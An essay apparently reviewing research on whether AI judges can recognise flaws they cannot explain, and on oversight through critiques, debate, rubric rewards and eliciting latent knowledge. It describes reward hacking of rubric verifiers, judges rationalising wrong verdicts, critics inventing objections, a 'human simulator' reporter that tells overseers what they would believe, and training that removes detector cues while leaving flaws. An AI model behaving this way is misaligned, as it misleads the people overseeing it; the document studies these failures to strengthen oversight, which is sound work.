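The correlation is weaker support than it seems. The number of judges mostly separates single decision-makers from crowds, so the correlation largely repeats the finding about crowd votes. Gaps among expert selections can also be small because every predictor did poorly. One list of the year's best very short stories showed no gap, but the full model scored only 0.593 on it.

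A crowd may also contain groups with different standards, each easy to state. The researchers saw this with posts that moderators had removed from four Reddit communities. Applying one set of weights to the criteria across all four communities scored 0.606, far below the full model's 0.889. With separate weights for each community, the same criteria scored between 0.696 and 0.837. Much of the apparent gap came from communities disagreeing about which criteria mattered. But splitting eight other tasks by subfield or topic did not close their gaps, so such disagreement can't be the general explanation.

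For citations, part of the problem seems to be that the judge reads one paper at a time. A judge can't confirm from a single abstract that an idea is new. Telling the second predictor how similar papers had fared closed 46% of the gap. The same kind of information closed only 12% of the gap for stories and none for jokes.

### What choosing by written criteria loses

The researchers then tested whether the gap affects which texts get chosen. In 16 tasks, people had picked from a group of texts, such as the answers to one question. The full model's top choice matched theirs more often than the criteria's did in 13 of the tasks. When the two predictors disagreed, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria about which paper would be highly cited, and 1.4 times as often about which mathematics answer was accepted.

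Spangher and colleagues also had three language models write 18 responses to each of a set of prompts, then ranked these alongside human responses using both predictors, the full model and the written criteria. The full model's top-ranked response was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top-ranked response was at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. They conclude that selecting by written criteria loses more of the unwritten part of preference than selecting with the full model loses of the written part.

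The first test is stronger evidence than the second because it uses real human choices. The second only shows how far two models agree, since no people judged the responses. Some asymmetry also comes from the setup, because the full model reads the whole text and can pick up whatever the criteria measure. The researchers did not train a model to satisfy the criteria and see how its writing changed.

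### Would better words close the gap?

Spangher and colleagues decline to call the gap tacit knowledge. They argue only that the other explanations they tested don't account for it, and they list the lack of expert-written rubrics among the study's limitations.

The criteria in CreativePreferences apply to a whole task, and other work suggests that criteria tailored to each story prompt might capture more of people's preferences. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper on training models with rubrics, reports that fixed, generic lists miss requirements specific to a prompt, and that rubrics capture human preferences better when their writers have a reference answer. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that general rubrics were hardly better than chance at predicting which research reports people preferred, while rubrics written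 for each question did much better.

But tailored rubrics also have to be written well. In *C2* (2026), a judge model became worse at predicting preferences when it used rubrics it had written itself. In *Auto-Rubric* (2025), additional rubrics soon stopped adding much on a dataset of preferences between AI assistants' answers, which the paper takes as evidence that a compact set of criteria governs human preferences. However, new rubrics can stop helping before the set captures everything, as happened in the search on stories, which levelled off at 0.665.

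The judge model may be a limitation too. The researchers tried six other judges on two tasks, and all did worse than Gemma. Combining all seven added at most 0.005. But every judge had to answer with a single score, and the researchers excluded reasoning models. In Mahmud's hardware test, the same Gemma model was more accurate when it reasoned before its verdict, so some criteria may work better with a judge that reasons first.

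Naming what the written criteria missed helped very little. The criteria gave the headline "Why is Archie not a prince?" a 10% chance of being among the most-read, and the full model gave it 86%. Among popular headlines that the criteria had underrated, 65% were curiosities or explainers, compared with 12% of similar headlines that both predictors rated well. This pattern is easy to describe, but most curiosities are not popular. Adding this description and ten others as criteria reduced the BBC gap only from 0.066 to 0.061, and the criteria still do not specify which curiosities people will click on.

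Descriptions of individual stories did much better than written criteria. A language model summarised each story in about 60 words without seeing its votes, and the researchers trained a model on the summaries instead of the stories. It scored 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the full stories, and kept 77% of that model's advantage over written criteria. Words can evidently carry most of the information that predicts upvotes. However, the model still had to learn how to judge the summaries from tens of thousands of verdicts, so the experiment doesn't produce a statement of what readers like.

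The result closest to a discriminator–critique gap came from asking Gemma directly whether a paper would be highly cited. Its answers scored 0.835, compared with 0.724 when the researchers combined programs with Gemma's scores on written criteria. However, Gemma may have recognised famous papers from its training, and its yes/no answers included no reasons. For stories, the criteria did better than Gemma's direct answers, which scored 0.607.

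## What the gap means for oversight that relies on written explanations

People can supervise a model by reading critiques of its answers, by judging a debate about them, or by writing down criteria and training the model to meet them. All three depend on somebody putting the flaw into words. A model that recognises a flaw but gives no reason may leave the supervisor with nothing to act on, and an invented reason may lead them to look for the flaw in the wrong place.

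### People judging with AI critiques

When a critic gives no reason, people have to find the flaw themselves. Saunders and colleagues' labellers usually missed planted flaws when working alone, so people would miss most flaws like these even if a model had recognised them.

An invented reason can lead the reader to reject a sound answer or fix the wrong part of a flawed one. *Judging the Justification* (2026) includes two rationales for the same correct choice between answers A and B. One is that B contains a conversion error. The other is largely that A is better presented, and it includes the false claim that B's conclusion, "about 5 minutes", is correct. Someone who read only the second would pick the right answer but believe B's wrong figure.

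Judging a critique isn't always easier than judging an answer, even though readers can check the reasons a critique gives. In Saunders and colleagues' study, labellers agreed about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful, which was no more often than they agreed on which of two answers was better. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, since both critiques can be valid.

A rationale that fits the verdict isn't good evidence that the verdict is correct either. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, annotators read the rationales that judges gave for wrong verdicts. They could tell which verdict the judge had reached from 87% of these rationales, and only 2% pointed to the correct verdict.

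*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people notice bad reasoning. Each of 800 people saw an image with a short scenario, a model's moral judgment of it, and the reasoning behind that judgment. The researchers asked them whether the reasoning contained an error. In some cases, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or made up a detail. The last column applies the correction for guessing that Carrigan and colleagues used for radiologists.

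| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Estimated share who noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 28% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 63% |
| Made-up detail | 66.3% | 60% |

Readers who missed an error trusted the model about as much as readers whose explanation had no planted error (3.12 and 3.23 out of seven). Readers who spotted an error trusted it less (1.99). Confident wording, such as "definitely", made people less likely to report errors but didn't change how much they trusted the model.

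These readers were assessing moral judgments, which often have no clear right answer, and some may have thought a missing step was too obvious to mention. Even so, the result is a bad sign for critiques that leave out the decisive flaw, because readers have nothing on the page to object to. Six models given the same task also did worst on missing steps, catching 30% to 68% of them. The share caught rose from 31% with a generic prompt to 79% with one that listed the types of error, with no more false alarms. It reached 90% with a prompt specifically about missing premises, but half of the explanations that had no planted error were also flagged.

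### Debate before a judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied debates in which one model proposes a solution, a second agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which use coloured grids. In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, adding the second model raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points. It made no difference in the other two.

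One of the judge's prompts for programming problems required a specific input and a step-by-step trace showing the wrong output before the judge could call a program incorrect. Under such a rule, a critic that correctly senses a bug but can't produce the input will lose unless the judge finds such an input. Prover–estimator debate avoids this problem by letting a debater win without locating the flaw.

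The same demand for a counterexample may encourage a judge to make one up. Elasky and colleagues suspect this happened in one debate, where both debaters correctly accepted a program but the judge rejected it, claiming that an index of −1 would overwrite the end of a list. The line of code just above prevented that. But a simpler prompt left the judge's scores in debates almost unchanged, so the demand can't have done much harm overall.

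Elasky and colleagues also sorted the judges' reasoning into four kinds:

- *Verification*: the judge does its own work, such as tracing the program on a new input.
- *Shortcut*: the judge repeats a debater's claim as if that were a check.
- *Frame inheritance*: the judge accepts the proposer's rule and checks the answer against that rule instead of the original task.
- *Rationalisation*: the judge constructs an explanation for a wrong verdict.

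In the pairings where debate helped, judges had verified the answer in at least 91% of their correct debate verdicts. In the other two pairings, they had done so in 16% to 53%. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, verified the answer in 82% of its correct verdicts after hearing only the proposer's defense, but in 31% after a full debate with a critic. It seems to have relied on the critic instead of checking the answer itself.

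The kind of bad reasoning depended on the kind of mistake. When judges accepted wrong programs, they had often taken shortcuts, and when they accepted wrong grids, they had nearly always adopted the proposer's rule. When they rejected correct solutions, between 67% and 100% of the verdicts contained a rationalisation, so a wrong rejection is likely to come with a detailed argument. Claude Opus alone labelled the reasoning, and nobody has checked its labels against human ones, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact percentages.

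Critics invented objections to correct solutions in 3% to 11% of their decisions about programs but in under 2% of those about grids. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a made-up rule is hard to defend when there are several worked examples to check it against, whereas a made-up trace can convince a judge that isn't running the program. Letting the judge run the program would prevent this.

### Training against written rubrics

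When no program can check an answer, developers often reward a model for meeting a list of written criteria, called a rubric. A second model, the verifier, decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is usually

```
reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria
```

With this reward, a flaw that the rubric leaves out doesn't lower the score, even if a judge would recognise it at once. A flaw that the rubric covers can also lower the score too little. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. Suppose a medical rubric gives five points for warning about a dangerous drug interaction and one point for each of ten minor details. An answer with every detail but no warning earns 10 of the 15 points, while one with the warning and four details earns 9.

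Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model on medical and science questions, with a verifier model judging which rubric criteria each answer met. They compared the verifier's decisions with those of three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier on medical questions, all three models rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. Typically, the verifier had credited an answer that contained only one of two required things, or had given credit for something the answer never stated. With a stronger verifier, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

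The stronger verifier didn't solve the problem of missing criteria. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. The judges without the rubric could tell that the answers were worse, but the reward didn't measure what was wrong with them. However, Mahmoud and colleagues' judges were also models, so a preference for short answers could explain some of the disagreement.

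### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a more general form of this worry in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by choosing complicated sequences of actions. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each sequence, and people approve sequences whose predicted video looks good. One sequence might let a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake. The video would look fine, but if the AI predicted it by working out that the thief would make the switch, the AI has information the people lack.

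The developers could train another part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can only train it on cases where they know the answer. Two quite different reporters would get all of those right:

- The *direct translator* turns what the AI has worked out into words.
- The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video.

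An honest answer differs from the answer people would believe only when people would be fooled, which is when the supervisor most needs honesty. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

A bare "no" from an honest reporter would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the theft worked. Christiano and colleagues also argue that explanations might be too expensive. In their example, a model that can both predict a protein's shape and explain why it folds that way might cost far more to train than a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, which would only predict the shape. So they think debate and similar methods wouldn't solve the problem even if the methods worked as intended.

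A positive discriminator–critique gap is a milder problem than the human simulator, because people can still learn from the model's verdict that something is wrong. With the human simulator, they can't rely on the verdict either. A discriminator trained on human labels could have the same fault, since predicting the labels only requires modeling what people would say.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can't always guarantee an honest model. In one of its examples, a model learns to judge code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, the labels don't determine whether the model learns to recognise correct code or code that the engineer would call correct. If the engineer would make mistakes on other code, training that doesn't favour one of these models over another that performs equally well can't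 guarantee an honest one. If the labels also contain mistakes that a model can learn, any model that performs optimally will reproduce them.

The theorem only rules out a guarantee. It doesn't estimate how often training would produce the wrong model, and developers may find methods that favour honest models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on evaluations of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking for the judgment of an ideal evaluator. This method faces much the same uncertainty, because the model may not extrapolate correctly to an evaluator it has never seen.

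### What an unexplained alarm is worth

Suppose a detector reviews 10,000 answers, of which 200 (2%) are flawed. It catches 80% of the flawed answers and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

```
true alarms  = 0.80 × 200   = 160
false alarms = 0.10 × 9,800 = 980
share of alarms that are real = 160 / 1,140 ≈ 14%
```

Suppose also that 60% of the true alarms, or 96, come with a correct explanation. A supervisor who acts only on those 96 ignores the other 64 flaws the detector flagged, so the share of flaws caught falls from 80% to 48%.

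Those 64 are mixed in with 980 false alarms, so only 6% of the alarms without a correct explanation point to a real flaw. That is still three times the rate of flaws among all answers, and nearly 14 times the rate among answers the detector passed.

Invented explanations make oversight worse if people sometimes believe them. If every false alarm came with a reason and people wrongly accepted one in ten of those reasons, they would reject 98 sound answers, slightly more than the 96 flawed answers they would reject for the right reason.

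The best response depends on how long checking takes. Suppose checking a stated reason takes five minutes, inspecting a whole answer takes an hour, and people make no mistakes at either. For the last row, suppose also that the detector's scores for sound and flawed answers follow bell curves of equal width.

| Response | Hours of work | Flaws found (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect every answer | 10,000 | 200 |
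| Inspect every alarm | 1,140 | 160 |
| Check every reason, then inspect the alarms that lack a correct one | 1,139 | 160 |
| Check every reason and drop the alarms that lack a correct one | 95 | 96 |
| Flag only 1% of sound answers by raising the cut-off, and inspect every alarm | 182 | 84 |

Checking the reasons first saves only one hour if people inspect the remaining alarms anyway, because most alarms are false and a false alarm has no correct reason to confirm. It saves a lot of time only if people skip those inspections, but then they miss the 64 flaws. Skipping saves 1,044 hours, or about 16 hours per missed flaw, so inspecting is worthwhile if catching a flaw is worth more than about 16 hours of work.

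### Choosing a response

Demanding a reason works well when a person or program can confirm the flaw. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested a version of this on mathematical proofs. One model proposes specific errors in a proof, and another call to the model checks each one. The system rejects the proof only if a check confirms that an error is real and serious. At a setting that rejected at most 5% of valid research-level proofs, it rejected 58% of the invalid ones. An alternative method, which sampled repeated verdicts and rejected a proof when enough were negative, caught 36%.

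Nie and colleagues also give a formula for the number of proofs that experts must review for each valid one they find:

```
reviews per valid proof = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))
```

Here p is the share of proofs that are valid, r the share of invalid proofs the system rejects, and f the share of valid proofs it wrongly rejects. If one proof in 20 is valid and f is 5%, experts who demand a reason would review about 9 proofs for each valid one, and experts who rely on repeated verdicts would review about 14.

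In this test, asking the model for reasons and checking them caught more bad proofs than relying on its verdicts. This is evidence against the idea that the verdicts draw on knowledge the model can't express, at least in mathematics. But checking reasons can't lead to a proof being rejected if the model never proposes the real error. Nie and colleagues also chose the cut-offs for both methods using the same proofs they tested them on.

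A supervisor who treats a model's unexplained alarm as grounds for inspection can find flaws that would be missed if the model had to give a reason. Hospitals do the same when they let a nurse who is worried about a patient call a team to the bedside without having to explain the worry. When the model does give reasons, the supervisor can use them to decide what to inspect first.

To judge the detector by its track record, people need cases where someone later finds out the truth. Kahneman and Klein require similar feedback before trusting an expert's intuition. The record should include how common flaws were. If 20% of the answers were flawed instead of 2%, the same detector's alarms would be right 67% of the time, not 14%. A good record on work that people can check is also weak evidence of how the detector will do on work they can't, because the human simulator would have an excellent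 record too.

The supervisor can also ask the detector for a probability and compare its past estimates with what happened. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from many of their responses. For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance, but weak models' stated probabilities were much less informative. Because the inferred beliefs also came from what the models wrote, this doesn't show that a stated probability reveals everything in their activations.

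Reading internal scores lets the supervisor rank alarms and correct a badly set threshold. In the example, 46% of alarms are real under a stricter threshold, but the supervisor misses more flaws than by demanding a reason. The scores are probably better used to choose which unexplained alarms to inspect, though outside supervisors often lack access to them. A probe trained on human labels may also have the human simulator's problem.

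### Objections to acting on unexplained alarms

People can't contest an alarm that gives no reason. This is a good argument against automatically rejecting flagged answers, especially when 86% of alarms are false, as in the example. It is a weaker argument against having a person inspect them, because the decision then depends on what the inspector finds, which the author can dispute. But an inspector who finds nothing will normally approve the answer, so inspection misses flaws that people can't see.

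Giving a reason doesn't guarantee that it will be considered fairly either. In one of Elasky and colleagues' debates, the critic traced a correct program but left out a step that updated a counter. The proposer pointed this out, but the critic repeated the same trace.

A model that flags a problem it can't explain may also be relying on a shortcut. In Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, models chose between two sets of advertisements with a 100-character limit. OpenAI's o3-mini chose correctly, but partly because the better set was labeled "Under 100 Characters". It didn't check the length, whereas the larger o3 did. Across the whole test, the two models chose about equally well, but o3-mini's reasons matched the human experts' reasons about half as often as o3's did.

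Wang and colleagues found that training a judge only on verdicts made its reasons match the experts' less often. Rewarding the reasons as well raised the match from 25% to 37% and also made the verdicts more accurate. This supports requiring reasons during training, even if nobody will read the judge's explanations later. A judge with a low match may have used a shortcut, or it may have found valid reasons that the experts didn't list. Matched pairs like Mahmud's, in which the sound and flawed answers share most of their superficial features, test for shortcuts more directly.

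Alarms can become less reliable when developers train a model to avoid them. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that training too hard against a learned reward model eventually lowers the score a better reward model gives. If training removes the cues the detector uses but leaves the flaws, its 80% catch rate could fall without anyone noticing. Developers can reduce this risk by using the detector only for inspection, but if they repeatedly discard models that trigger alarms, they may still end up selecting models that avoid them.

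Written reasons don't avoid this problem, as Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics show. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes monitoring for it by having a stronger judge from another model family grade the answers every 20 training steps. If its scores increasingly differ from the training judge's, the model may be learning to exploit the training judge. Developers can then see which rubric criteria the two judges disagree about and rewrite them. If they were using an unexplained detector instead, they could see that it had become less reliable but might not know which cue had failed.
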